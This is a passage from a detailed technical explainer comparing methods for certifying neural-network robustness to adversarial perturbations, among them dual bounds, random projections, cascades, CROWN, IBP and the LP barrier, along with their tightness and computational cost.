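The bound also gives each image its own certified radius, the largest $\epsilon$ at which $J$ stays positive. Wong and Kolter computed this radius with Newton's method in five or six steps. For correctly classified MNIST images, it was around 0.007 after ordinary training and about 0.1 after training at radius 0.1.

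### Dual layers for other architectures

The original derivation covers networks that alternate linear layers and ReLUs. Wong and colleagues extended it to networks in which a layer can receive input from any earlier layer. Their method builds the dual network from one piece per operation, the way automatic differentiation software assembles a gradient.

The pieces come from the Fenchel conjugate. The conjugate of a function $f$ is

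$$f^*(y) = \max_x \big(x^\top y - f(x)\big),$$

the largest amount by which the linear function with slope $y$ exceeds $f$. Each operation in the network has a conjugate that measures its contribution to the dual problem. A dual layer consists of a rule for passing $\nu$ backwards through the operation and an upper bound $h$ on this conjugate. Together, the dual layers give

$$J = -\nu_1^\top x - \epsilon\|\nu_1\|_* - \sum_i h_i,$$

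where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm, which is the $\ell_1$ norm for $\ell_\infty$ balls and the $\ell_2$ norm for $\ell_2$ balls.

For a linear layer, the rule is $\nu_i = W_i^\top \nu_{i+1}$ and $h_i = \nu_{i+1}^\top b_i$, with no loss of precision. For a ReLU layer, the rule is $\nu_i = D_i\nu_{i+1}$ and $h_i$ is the sum of $-l_{i,j}[\nu_{i,j}]_+$ over the unstable units. In the two-input network, suppose the unstable unit's entry is 1 in $\nu_{i+1}$ and 0.5 in $\nu_i$. The conjugate is then the maximum of $\max(\hat z, 0) - 0.5\hat z$ for $\hat z$ between −2 and 2. This maximum is 1, reached at both ends of the interval, and the ReLU rule gives the same value, $h = 2 \times 0.5 = 1$. The linear and ReLU rules together reproduce Wong and Kolter's original bound.

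A skip connection sends a layer's output directly to a later layer, and the dual network has the same connection in the opposite direction. If layer $j$ feeds both the next layer and layer $i$, its dual vector is the sum $W_j^\top\nu_{j+1} + \nu_i$. Residual networks, which rely on skip connections, can therefore be trained with the bound too.

Batch normalisation is linear once its mean and variance are fixed, as they are at test time. During training, Wong and colleagues use the current batch's statistics as an approximation. They found that normalisation could help training converge but loosened the bound, because it centres pre-activations near zero, where the triangles are larger. Shi and colleagues later found, however, that batch normalisation lowered the certified error in IBP training.

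### Estimating a norm with Cauchy projections

Most of the computation for the bounds comes from two terms, $\|\hat\nu_1\|_1$ and the sum over unstable units. Each hidden unit needs its own pair of limits, and so its own vector $\hat\nu_1$, with one entry for every input coordinate. The algorithm needs every entry separately because it takes absolute values before adding. If the terms were plain sums, it could compute them for all units at once by sending a single vector forward through the linear dual network.

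Wong and colleagues avoid this by estimating the norms from random numbers with a standard Cauchy distribution, whose density is $1/(\pi(1 + t^2))$. Let $v$ be a fixed vector, and let $R_1, R_2, \dots$ be independent Cauchy numbers. The weighted sum

$$v_1R_1 + v_2R_2 + \dots$$

has the same distribution as a single Cauchy number multiplied by $\|v\|_1$. Normal random numbers behave similarly, but with the $\ell_2$ norm in place of the $\ell_1$ norm, so Wong and colleagues use them for $\ell_2$ perturbations.

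The absolute value of a standard Cauchy number is below 1 exactly half the time, so its median is 1. The median of the absolute weighted sum is therefore $\|v\|_1$. With a matrix $R$ that has $r$ columns of independent Cauchy numbers, the estimate is

$$\|v\|_1 \approx \mathrm{median}\,\big(|v^\top R|\big),$$

where the median is over the $r$ entries. An average would not work, because a Cauchy distribution has such heavy tails that it has no mean.

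In the two-input network, $v = \hat\nu_1 = (-0.1, -0.1)$ and its true $\ell_1$ norm is 0.2. Suppose three columns of $R$ are $(0.3, 1.5)$, $(-2.0, 0.6)$ and $(4.1, -0.9)$. Their dot products with $v$ have absolute values 0.18, 0.14 and 0.32, so the estimate is the median, 0.18.

The sum over unstable units needs one more step. Since $[a]_+ = (|a| + a)/2$ and every $l_j$ in the sum is negative,

$$\sum_j l_j[\nu_j]_+ = \frac12\Big(\sum_j l_j\nu_j - \sum_j |l_j\nu_j|\Big).$$

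The first part is a plain sum, which takes only one extra vector to compute. The second is an $\ell_1$ norm, which the median method can estimate if the random numbers are first multiplied by the $l_j$.

Because the dual network is linear, the algorithm can pass the $r$ random vectors through the layers and obtain $v^\top R$ for every unit at once, without forming the individual vectors $v$. With $r$ fixed, the amount of computation grows linearly with the number of hidden units instead of quadratically. Gradients also take less memory, since they flow only through the entries that are the medians.

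### Why the estimate is not a certificate

A median estimate can be too low. In the example, the estimate of 0.18 gives $J = 0.22$, higher than the exact dual bound of 0.2. This is still a valid lower bound because the true minimum is 0.4, but in another network a similar error could make $J$ positive for an input that has an adversarial example. The pre-activation bounds used in training are also estimates, so an error in an early layer can affect the triangles in all later layers.

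Training can tolerate such errors because it needs only a useful direction in which to change the weights. At test time, Wong and colleagues compute the bound exactly and use it to get their certified error rates. This is easier than exact training because the computer doesn't have to store intermediate results for gradients.

On MNIST, Wong and colleagues report that only 10 projections gave test errors comparable to those from exact training. Even with 50 projections, though, the small network's certified error at radius 0.1 was 4.99%, compared with 4.48% for exact training. They also found that the gap between training and test error was smaller with fewer projections, and suggested that the extra randomness forces the network to generalise.

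For a network too large for the exact calculation, "Scaling provable adversarial defenses" proposes a bound that holds with high probability. It estimates each norm using the geometric mean of the absolute values instead of the median, because there is a known limit on how often the geometric mean estimate falls too low. Dividing the estimate by a number below 1 adds a safety margin. The certificate is valid if none of the norm estimates used to compute it is too low.

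For Wong and Kolter's MNIST network, this takes 6,572 estimates. The first hidden layer has 3,136 units, the second 1,568 and the third 100. Each unit needs one estimate for the input term and another for each earlier ReLU layer, so the total is

$$3{,}136 + 2 \times 1{,}568 + 3 \times 100 = 6{,}572.$$

If the chance of any failure is to be at most 1%, each estimate can fail with a probability of only about 1.5 in a million. A single geometric mean would need too many projections to be this reliable, so the method takes the largest of 10 independent geometric means, which is too low only if all 10 are. Each mean may then fail with a probability of 0.26, since $0.26^{10}$ is about 1.5 in a million. According to Wong and colleagues, 200 projections per mean are enough if each result is divided by 0.78.

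These settings require 2,000 random vectors in total and increase every norm estimate by 28%, so the resulting bound is both uncertain and looser than the exact one. The 1% applies to the random draw for a single certificate, so over 10,000 test images, an average of up to 100 certificates could rest on at least one estimate that is too low.

### Cascades

Training with the dual bound also limits how much of its capacity a network uses. In a network with one hidden layer, the loss includes the term $\epsilon\|W_1^\top D W_2^\top\|_1$, which penalises large weights more heavily as the radius grows. Wong and colleagues found that many convolutional filters ended up with all-zero weights, even in large networks.

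Their remedy is a cascade, a series of networks each trained only on the images that the earlier ones could not certify. At test time, the cascade returns the first network's prediction if that network can certify it. Otherwise the image goes to the second network, and so on. If no network can certify its prediction, the cascade returns no certificate.

Cascades lowered the reported robust error in every experiment, for example from 46.1% to 36.4% for a residual network on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255. They also raised the clean error, from 31.7% to 35.9% in the same case.

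However, each certificate covers only the network that produced it, so an earlier network may still take over when the input moves. Suppose that inputs are single numbers, the radius is 1, and the first network outputs "three" above −0.5 and "eight" below. At input 0, the ball extends down to −1, so the first network cannot certify its output. If the second network outputs "eight" everywhere nearby, it certifies that label and the cascade returns "eight". At input 0.8, the ball extends down only to −0.2, so the first network certifies "three" and the cascade returns "three". The cascade's label changes within the ball around 0 even though both labels were certified. The robust errors reported for cascades are therefore not proven upper bounds on the error of the whole cascade, unlike those for single networks.

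### Optimising the multipliers

*A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) applies duality to the original network rather than to the triangles that Wong and Kolter start from. The method first computes limits for every activation, for instance with interval arithmetic, and holds them fixed. It then gives each equation in the network a multiplier and searches for the multipliers that make the bound as tight as possible.

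For a network with one hidden layer and a margin of $w^\top \mathrm{ReLU}(\hat z)$ plus a constant, the bound is

$$\sum_j \min_{l_j \le \hat z_j \le u_j} \big(w_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat z_j) - \mu_j\hat z_j\big) \;+\; \min_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \mu^\top(Wx' + b) \;+\; \text{constant}.$$

The dual drops the constraint $\hat z = Wx' + b$ and adds its violation, weighted by the multipliers $\mu$, to the objective. The minimisation then separates into small problems, one for each unit and one for the input. Solving a ReLU's problem requires evaluating the objective only at $l$, 0 and $u$. Any choice of $\mu$ gives a valid bound.

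In the two-input network, $w = (1, -0.4)$. With the multipliers $\mu = (0, 0)$, the units are independent of the input and of each other, and the bound is −0.4, the same as IBP's. With $\mu = (0.5, -0.4)$, both unit problems have a minimum of 0, the input problem gives −1, and the bound is $-1 + 1.2 = 0.2$, the same as Wong and Kolter's. With $\mu = (0.4, -0.4)$, the bound is 0.4. On this network, the three methods differ only in their choice of multipliers.

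The bound is a concave function of the multipliers, so an uphill search cannot get stuck at a worse local maximum. Dvijotham and colleagues use a subgradient method, a form of gradient ascent for functions with corners. They can stop it at any time and still have a valid bound. They can also apply the same procedure to hidden units, then rerun the search with the resulting tighter limits.

For ReLU networks, the best multipliers provably give exactly the LP bound for the same pre-activation limits. Searching for them takes many passes per image, compared with one for Wong and Kolter's method, but the search can reach the optimum where fixed slopes may not.

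Their framework also covers activations other than ReLU. A sigmoid or tanh unit has its own one-dimensional problem with an explicit solution, and a max-pooling unit requires a short search. The set of allowed inputs can be any set over which a linear function is easy to optimise. For example, if an attacker may change at most $k$ pixels, the last minimisation picks the $k$ pixels that lower the bound most.

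Another of their tests used two MNIST digits at once. An attacker could divide a fixed perturbation budget between the two images, and the method bounded how far the sum of the predicted digits could be from the true sum. Each verification problem in the image experiments had a time limit of 300 seconds, which is acceptable for checking a trained network but too long for a training step.

### A second network that predicts the multipliers

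*Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* (Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues, 2018) uses this bound in training by predicting the multipliers instead of searching for them. The best multipliers for one image tend to resemble those for others, so a second network, the verifier, can learn to predict them from the classifier's activations and the correct label. Any multipliers give a valid bound, so a bad prediction loosens the bound but cannot produce a false certificate.

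The classifier and verifier train together on a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and a penalty based on the predicted bound. Training adjusts the verifier's weights to tighten the bound, and the classifier's weights to fit the data and make the bound easier to satisfy. The perturbation radius increases during the first half of training, as in Wong and Kolter's MNIST training.

Dvijotham and colleagues compared three verifiers. The first always outputs zero for every multiplier, which makes the bound equal to that of interval propagation. The second predicts the multipliers for each layer separately, from that layer's activations and the label. The third passes information backwards through all the layers and then forwards again, because the best multipliers for one layer depend on those for neighbouring layers.

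The learned verifiers gave lower certified errors than the zero verifier on all three data sets. The best learned verifier was ahead by about 0.6 percentage points on MNIST, 1.4 on CIFAR-10 and 4.4 on SVHN. Plain intervals therefore already performed almost as well on MNIST and CIFAR-10 several months before Gowal and colleagues, an overlapping group at DeepMind, published their IBP recipe.

### Fast-Lin and CROWN

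Two other methods from 2018, Fast-Lin and CROWN, compute similar bounds without explicitly using duality. They use bound propagation, the technique behind SDP-CROWN. They bound each ReLU above and below with a line, then propagate these bounds through the network to get a lower bound on the margin that is linear in the input. The hand calculation for the two-input network worked the same way.

Salman, Yang and colleagues showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that a single backward recursion covers all of these methods. For an unstable ReLU, the upper line is the top edge of the triangle and the lower line is $z = \alpha\hat z$. Fast-Lin gives both lines the same slope, $u/(u - l)$, so it computes the same bound as Wong and Kolter's fixed choice. DeepZ also uses parallel lines, which is why the zonotope gave 0.2 as well. CROWN lets the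 lower slope differ from the upper one and chooses it separately for each unit.

Salman and colleagues also proved that relaxing the network and then taking the dual gives the same best bound as taking the dual of the original problem directly. For ReLU networks, this best bound is the LP bound. Better slopes or multipliers can close the gap between 0.2 and 0.4 in the two-input network, but if a network's LP bound is negative, no slopes or multipliers can certify it unless the pre-activation bounds also improve.

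## How tight is each bound on the same network?

The bounds for the two-input network range from −2.4, given by the norm product, to the true minimum of 0.4. The last column of the table gives the largest radius at which each method can certify the network.

| Method | Lower bound on the margin at radius 1 | Certifies the network at radii below |
|---|---|---|
| Norm product | −2.4 | 1/7 |
| Semidefinite slope bound | −1.6 | 1/5 |
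| IBP | −0.4 | 1/2 |
| Dual bound with fixed slopes, zonotope | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| LP bound | 0.4 | 2 |
| Exact solver | 0.4 | no limit |

The later semidefinite relaxation solves a separate program for each input. At radius 1 it gives a bound of 0.23, which is between the dual bound and the LP bound.

Some of these methods rank differently on other networks, and the size of the gaps between them depends heavily on how the network was trained.

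### Where intervals beat the dual bound

Suppose the margin is just the first hidden unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, on the same inputs. Its true minimum is 0, and IBP gives exactly 0. The dual bound with fixed slopes bounds the ReLU from below by the line $0.5(x_1 + x_2)$, which falls to −1 at the corner $x_1 = x_2 = -1$.

The same happens at every unstable ReLU. Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, shows that the fixed slope gives a single unit the lower bound

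$$\frac{ul}{u - l},$$

which is always negative, although the unit's output never is. The upper bound is exact. For a given distance between $l$ and $u$, the error is largest when zero lies in the middle, where it equals a quarter of that distance. In the example the distance is 4 and the error is 1.

Later layers can magnify this error. Suppose a second layer multiplies the unit's output by 10 and applies another ReLU. Interval bounds are enough to prove that the second unit is always on, so it adds no error of its own, but the linear bound carried back to the input is now −10. A third layer of the same kind makes it −100. The true minimum and the interval bound are both still 0. Tang proves that in such networks a linear bound carried back to the input can be arbitrarily worse than one that starts from the intervals of a later layer. In his examples, where all weights are positive and equal,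 the error grows with depth if the weights into each unit sum to more than 1 and shrinks if they sum to less.

The LP bound avoids this problem, because it is never looser than IBP if both start from the same pre-activation limits. IBP treats an unstable unit as a box, with pre-activations from $l$ to $u$ and outputs from 0 to $u$, and the LP's triangle lies inside that box. IBP therefore allows every combination of activations that the LP allows, and a minimum over fewer combinations cannot be lower. The guarantee also holds if the LP starts from tighter limits, since these shrink the triangles. But limits from the fixed-slope dual bound may be looser than the intervals, in which case the guarantee no longer applies.

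The fixed-slope dual bound has no such guarantee even with good limits. For the single unit, only a slope of 0 would reach the LP bound.

Whether IBP or the semidefinite slope bound is tighter also depends on the network. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, IBP gives a lower bound of 0, which is tighter than the slope bound's −2. For the difference between two identical copies of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + 2)$, which is always zero, the slope bound is tighter, at −2 compared with IBP's −4.

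### A random network

With several hidden layers, intervals can become far wider than the set they enclose. Wong and Kolter drew random weights for a network with two inputs, four hidden layers of 100 units and two outputs. With only two inputs, they could cover the ball with a dense grid of points and see almost exactly which outputs were possible. At radius 0.05, they found the following ranges.

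| | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| True range | 1.81 to 1.85 | −1.33 to −1.29 |
| Layer-by-layer intervals | −11.68 to 13.47 | −16.36 to 11.48 |

The interval for the first output is roughly 600 times as wide as the true range. The first output exceeds the second by at least 3.1 everywhere in the ball, but the interval bounds allow it to be as much as 23.16 below the second. Wong and Kolter's relaxation followed the true set closely. They called the interval bounds essentially vacuous and "not of particular use" for robust classification.

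That was a fair description of the network they tested, but its weights were random. They did not test interval bounds on a network trained to keep those bounds tight.

On random networks, their relaxation was also an extremely good approximation at small radii but much weaker at 0.25, because a larger radius makes more units unstable and each triangle larger. After training with the dual bound, the radius mattered much less. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 500 units on a data set of human activities, at radii from 0.05 to 1, and compared the certified error with the error under a one-step gradient attack. At radius 0.05 the certified error was 22.80% and the attack error was 22.20%, and at 0.5 they were 67.86% and 67.32%. The true worst-case error lies between the two figures, so the bound overstates it by at most 0.6 points in either case. At radius 1 both figures were 81.80%,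 but so was the clean error, which suggests that the network had more or less stopped telling inputs apart.

A single hidden layer is an easy case. On Wong and Kolter's convolutional MNIST network, the dual bound gave a certified error of 5.82% at radius 0.1. Tjeng and colleagues later used an exact solver to compute the true figure, which was 4.38%.

### The dual bound against the linear program

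The dual bound can be loose because its slopes are poor or because the triangle relaxation is loose. To isolate the effect of the slopes, Wong and Kolter compared the dual bound with the exact solution of the linear program on three MNIST networks: one trained robustly, one trained ordinarily and one with random weights. They report that the dual bound was extremely close to the LP bound on the robustly trained network and much less close on the other two, though they show this only in plots. The small gap on the robustly trained network means that fixing the slopes lost little tightness there, but the comparison doesn't measure how far the LP bound is from the true worst case.

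Salman and colleagues measured both gaps. Their framework covers every method that relaxes one unit at a time, including IBP and the dual methods. The triangle is the tightest such relaxation of a ReLU, so no method in this family can beat the LP bound computed with the tightest limits the family allows. Salman and colleagues call this a convex relaxation barrier.

The barrier exists because the tightest convex relaxation of each unit separately is not the tightest relaxation of all the units together. In the two-input network, this matters at radius 1.5, where the second hidden unit becomes unstable, with pre-activations from −1 to 5. When $x_1 + x_2 = 0$, the true outputs are $z_1 = 0$ and $z_2 = 2$, and the margin is 0.4. The second unit's triangle relaxation also allows $z_2 = 2.5$ at that point, which lowers the margin to 0.2. At radius 2, the triangle allows $z_2 = 3$ and the LP bound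 reaches zero. The tightest convex relaxation of both units together would give 0.4 again.

The limit does not apply to methods outside the framework, such as exact solvers, the semidefinite relaxations, the bounds on local slopes, and relaxations that treat several inputs to a unit jointly.

### How high is the barrier in practice?

A theoretical limit matters only if existing methods are close to it and it is far from the true value. Salman and colleagues tested this by computing the LP bound in full. Working layer by layer, they solved two linear programs for every hidden unit to find its lower and upper bounds, then one more for each rival class. The programs within a layer are independent, so the group spread them over a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time.

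The table shows their results for an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units. The exact solver had an hour per problem. Where it ran out of time, the table gives the range in which the true worst-case error must lie.

| Training | Radius | PGD error | Exact solver | LP bound | Dual bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| PGD | 0.03 | 4.17% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
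| PGD | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Dual bound | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Dual bound | 0.2 | 33.85% | 36.33% | 37.50% | 41.67% |
| Dual bound | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |
| Dual bound | 0.4 | 81.85% | 83.17% | 83.62% | 87.89% |

For the network trained against PGD at radius 0.1, the linear programs lowered the certified error by almost 10 points, to 61.59%. The exact solver proved that the true error was at most 34.37%, so at least 27 points of the LP bound come from relaxing each unit separately. The results for ordinary training are similar. On either kind of network, a faster or better way of choosing slopes would leave most of the gap between the certified and true error.

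The results differ for networks trained with the dual bound. At radius 0.3, the dual bound was 7 points too high and the LP bound only 0.32. Nearly all the looseness at that radius came from the fixed slopes, including their effect on the pre-activation limits, and very little from the triangles. At radius 0.1, the linear programs removed only about 1 of the 3.9 excess points, so most of the looseness came from the triangles. Salman and colleagues give little weight to the larger improvements because the networks are so inaccurate at those radii, with a clean error of 39.22% at 0.3. Even so, the barrier seems to matter mainly for networks trained without regard to certification.

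They also used the linear programs and the dual bound to find the largest radius each method could certify around each of ten MNIST and ten CIFAR-10 images. They compared this with the smallest radius at which PGD found an adversarial example. On MNIST networks with ordinary or PGD training, PGD's radius was 1.5 to 5 times the certified one. The ratio was below 1.5 for MNIST networks trained with the dual bound, and between 1.5 and 2 on CIFAR-10 for every training method. The full linear programs certified only slightly larger radii than the dual bound. Ten images per dataset is a small sample. PGD may also miss closer adversarial examples, so the attack could account for part of these gaps.

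### Networks trained with intervals

Interval bounds can be nearly exact on a network trained with IBP, even though they are too loose to be useful on a random network. Gowal and colleagues certified their IBP-trained networks twice, once with interval bounds alone and once with the mixed-integer solver.

| Data set | Radius | Certified error, IBP | Certified error, mixed-integer solver |
|---|---|---|---|
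| MNIST | 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.23% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 4.53% | 4.48% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.05% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 15.01% | 14.88% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 55.88% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 68.44% | 67.96% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 39.35% | 37.60% |

On MNIST at radius 0.3, interval bounds failed to certify only 0.16% of the test images that the solver could certify. The gap was much wider on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, almost 6 points. It was also large in relative terms on MNIST at radius 0.1, where IBP's error bound was nearly a third higher than the solver's. The gaps to the true error may be somewhat larger than the table shows, because the solver could run out of time on some images.

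Gowal and colleagues also trained a small network on 13 points in a square and plotted the true set of outputs for inputs near one of the points, together with its interval box. The box was very loose at first and tightened around the set during training.

Zhang and colleagues found that CROWN often gave very loose bounds on IBP-trained networks, although it is usually much tighter than IBP. In *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021) traced this to the lines that CROWN uses as lower bounds for unstable ReLUs. Its usual rule is to choose the lower line that minimizes the area between it and the upper line. If $u$ is larger than $|l|$, that line is $z = \hat z$, and otherwise it is $z = 0$. For a unit with $l = -1$ and $u = 2$, the rule gives $z = \hat z$, which allows an output of −1, while IBP's lower bound is 0.

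IBP is a special case of CROWN in which both lines are flat, one at the unit's lowest possible output and one at its highest. Lyu and colleagues therefore suggest using lines they call tight. For an unstable unit, the lower line stays flat at zero and the upper line is the sloping edge of the triangle. Both lie within IBP's flat lines over the unit's whole range, and Lyu and colleagues prove that CROWN with tight lines is never looser than IBP.

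They tested the two sets of lines on a large CIFAR-10 network trained with IBP, at radius 8/255. CROWN needed more memory than their GPU had, so they used three variants that need less. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and applies CROWN only to the final margins. Linear bound propagation (LBP) carries linear bounds forward from the input, one layer at a time. CROWN-LBP uses LBP for the hidden layers and CROWN for the margins. With intervals alone, the certified error was 70.10%.

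| Method | Certified error, usual lines | Certified error, tight lines |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | 85.66% | 70.01% |
| LBP | 100% | 70.05% |
| CROWN-LBP | 99.99% | 69.98% |

With the usual lines, LBP's average lower bound on the margin was about −246,000, compared with −12 for CROWN-IBP and 2.1 for IBP. LBP's bound is probably this loose because of the kind of error growth in Tang's examples, where a lower line that dips below zero in one layer loosens the limits for the next, and the error multiplies. CROWN-IBP prevents part of this growth by taking its hidden-layer limits from intervals.

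Tight lines fixed the problem but gave bounds barely better than IBP's. Most units in the IBP-trained network were always off, and every method uses the same line, $z = 0$, for those units. In an ordinary network, Lyu and colleagues found that more than 95% of units were unstable, so sloping lines can help far more. On an MNIST classifier with ordinary training, CROWN's usual lines generally gave tighter bounds than the tight lines did, so neither rule is best for every network.

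The two-input network shows the same trade-off. Tight lines give a lower bound of −0.4, no better than IBP, while the fixed slope of 0.5 gives 0.2, which certifies the network. As with zonotopes, a verifier can keep the tighter of the IBP and dual bounds. Tang does this for the hidden units as well as the margin, so the result is never worse than IBP. With fixed slopes, this combination gives 0.2 for the two-input network and 0 for the single ReLU on which the dual bound alone gave −1.

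## What does each bound cost to compute?

For one image, IBP needs about as much computation as two forward passes through the network. The exact dual bound can need one pass for each input coordinate and one for each unstable unit, or roughly 900 passes on the small MNIST network after training. With random projections, the number of passes doesn't depend on the width of the layers. The LP bound, the per-input semidefinite bound and exact solvers are too slow for a training step, so researchers use them only on trained networks.

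### How time and memory grow

In a fully connected network with $L$ layers of $n$ units, one forward pass takes about $Ln^2$ multiplications, one per weight. The table gives time in forward passes where possible. In it, $d$ is the number of input coordinates, $N$ the total number of hidden units, $k$ the number of unstable hidden units and $r$ the number of projections. Memory is the approximate number of values a method stores at once while bounding one image.

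| Method | Time per image | Memory per image |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | up to $2^k$ linear programs per rival class | one linear program, plus a list of open cases |
| Semidefinite bound, general-purpose solver | polynomial, at least $N^4$ steps | $N^4$ |
| LP bound | polynomial, one program per rival class | at least one number per weight |
| Exact dual bound | up to $d + k$ passes | $(d + k)\,n$ |
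| Zonotope | up to $d + k$ passes | $(d + k)\,n$ |
| Dual bound with $r$ projections | up to about $rL$ passes | $rLn$ |
| IBP | 2 passes | $2n$ |

Training takes more memory than the last column shows, because computing gradients requires the intermediate values from every layer. For the last four methods, $n$ in that column becomes roughly $N$. If most units are unstable, the memory for the exact dual bound then grows with the square of the network's size.

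For exact solvers, the table gives only the worst case. The LP bound's memory figure reflects the linear program's constraints, which contain every weight in the network. Computing the tightest pre-activation limits takes two linear programs per hidden unit, and the final bound takes one per rival class, so a network with 4,804 hidden units and ten classes needs up to 9,617 linear programs per image.

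The semidefinite memory figure comes from Dathathri and colleagues and applies to general-purpose solvers, which need at least $N^4$ steps to fill that much memory. Two semidefinite methods avoid these rates. Dathathri and colleagues' own solver uses memory that grows linearly with $N$, and the older slope bound requires solving its programs only once per network.

**The exact dual bound** requires sending one vector forward from each input coordinate and each unstable unit. The small MNIST network has 784 inputs and, after training with the dual bound, about 121 unstable units, so it needs roughly 900 vectors. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, would need 150,528 vectors for the inputs alone. Wong and Kolter called the calculation completely infeasible at that scale.

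*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the time for a fully connected network with $L$ layers of $n$ units as about $L^2n^3$, which is $Ln$ times as long as a forward pass. Wong and colleagues describe the growth as quadratic in the number of hidden units, $N$. The two statements are compatible because, if each unit in a convolutional network takes a fixed amount of work, a forward pass takes time proportional to $N$, and $N$ passes take time proportional to $N^2$.

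With convolutions, the real slowdown can be worse than one would estimate by counting passes. Graphics cards have fast routines for applying a convolution to an image, but Zhang and colleagues point out that there is no efficient routine for multiplying two convolutions with a diagonal matrix between them. Existing programs unfold at least one of the convolutions into an ordinary matrix, or store both as sparse matrices, and graphics cards process either form inefficiently.

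**Zonotopes.** These grow in the same way as the exact dual bound, with one generator in place of each vector.

The random projection algorithm propagates $r$ random vectors from the input and adds another $r$ at each ReLU layer. With 50 projections, the small MNIST network needs about 200 vectors, however wide its layers are. By the end of training, this reduces computation on that network only about four- or fivefold compared with the exact bound. The reduction is larger early in training, when more units are unstable, and larger still in big networks.

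IBP takes two forward passes, one for the centres of the intervals and one for their radii. CROWN-IBP uses IBP's bounds for the hidden layers and adds only one backward pass for each incorrect class, or nine passes for ten classes.

### Measurements of the dual bound

Wong and Kolter needed about 5 hours to train their MNIST classifier for 100 epochs on one Titan X graphics card. They estimated this was 100 to 1,000 times as long as ordinary training would take.

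Wong and colleagues trained the same architecture with 10 random projections in less than a minute per epoch, using under 700 megabytes of memory on a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti. The exact version had required gigabytes. Most of their experiments used 50 projections and took the following times per epoch.

| Network | Hidden units | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small | 4,804 | 74 |
| MNIST, large | 48,064 | 667 |
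| MNIST, residual | 82,536 | 2,174 |
| CIFAR-10, small | 6,244 | 48 |
| CIFAR-10, large | 62,464 | 466 |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 107,496 | 1,685 |

Their table lists 28,064 units for the large MNIST network, but the layer sizes add up to 48,064, which Tjeng and colleagues also report.

On CIFAR-10, the large network has ten times as many hidden units as the small one and took almost ten times as long to train, which is consistent with linear growth. The residual network has 17 times as many units as the small one but took 35 times as long. Its greater depth probably explains part of the difference, since each additional ReLU layer needs its own set of random vectors. At 1,685 seconds per epoch, its 60 epochs take about 28 hours.

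To isolate the effect of size, they also timed a single convolutional layer on MNIST-sized inputs, adding filters to increase the number of hidden units. On a Titan X, the exact bound ran out of memory at about 50,000 units (the paper gives both 52,800 and 50,280). Storing one single-precision number for every pair of 50,000 units would take 10 of the card's 12 gigabytes. With projections, the time grew linearly with the number of units and reached 0.96 seconds at 4,202,240 units.

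That figure does not show how large a network the method can train, because it comes from a benchmark of a single layer on one small input at a time. Deeper networks need extra sets of vectors, and training uses full batches. The largest network Wong and colleagues trained had 107,496 hidden units. Gowal and colleagues could not scale the method from their medium network, which has about 47,000 hidden units on CIFAR-10, to their large one.

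### IBP and the dual bound on the same hardware

The times above come from different GPUs and programs, so they are a poor basis for comparing methods. Gowal and colleagues timed four kinds of training on one Titan Xp GPU, using the small MNIST network.

| Training method | Time per epoch | Relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.5 seconds | 1 |
| IBP | 3.5 seconds | 2.3 |
| Adversarial, seven PGD steps | 8.5 seconds | 5.7 |
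| Dual bound, 50 projections | 2 minutes | 80 |

IBP was faster than adversarial training because each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass, while the interval bounds add only two passes to the ordinary one. The dual bound took about 34 times as long as IBP. Wong and colleagues' figure of 74 seconds would make the ratio about 21, but their small network has fewer units (6,244 on CIFAR-10, compared with about 8,300 in Gowal and colleagues' version), and they may have used a different GPU.

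Zhang and colleagues used an RTX 2080 Ti, a card with 11 gigabytes of memory, to compare the methods on a wider range of networks. The table shows the time for a whole training run of 100 epochs on MNIST or 200 on CIFAR-10. The dual bound again uses 50 projections.

| Network | IBP | CROWN-IBP | Dual bound | Dual bound relative to IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 convolutional layers, 4–8 filters | 4 min | 6 min | 28 min | 7 |
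| MNIST, 3 convolutional layers, 4–8 filters | 4 min | 9 min | 2.6 h | 35 |
| MNIST, 4 convolutional layers, 16–32 filters | 6 min | 16 min | 9.9 h | 98 |
| MNIST, 3 convolutional layers, 64–128 filters | 17 min | 61 min | 44.7 h | 156 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 convolutional layers, 8–16 filters | 12 min | 19 min | 40 min | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers, 32–64 filters | 23 min | 69 min | 14.2 h | 36 |

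The dual bound takes between 3 and 156 times as long as IBP. Zhang and colleagues write that it can slow training by a factor of hundreds, somewhat more than their own measurements with projections show. Part of the variation probably comes from the hardware. IBP took only 50% longer on the third network than on the first, although the third is far larger, which suggests that small networks leave much of the GPU idle. Zhang and colleagues also had to reduce the batch size for the dual bound when a batch did not fit in memory, and smaller batches use a GPU less efficiently.

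CROWN-IBP took 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as IBP, much less than one would expect from its nine extra passes. Zhang and colleagues explain that they compute the tighter bound only while the radius is increasing, and that its larger batches of arithmetic use the GPU more efficiently. On one small MNIST network, the dual bound with projections was 8 times slower than CROWN-IBP and used 4 times as much memory.

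These measurements date from 2018 and 2019. A newer GPU would shorten all the times but would not change the number of passes each method needs.

### Time per epoch and time per network

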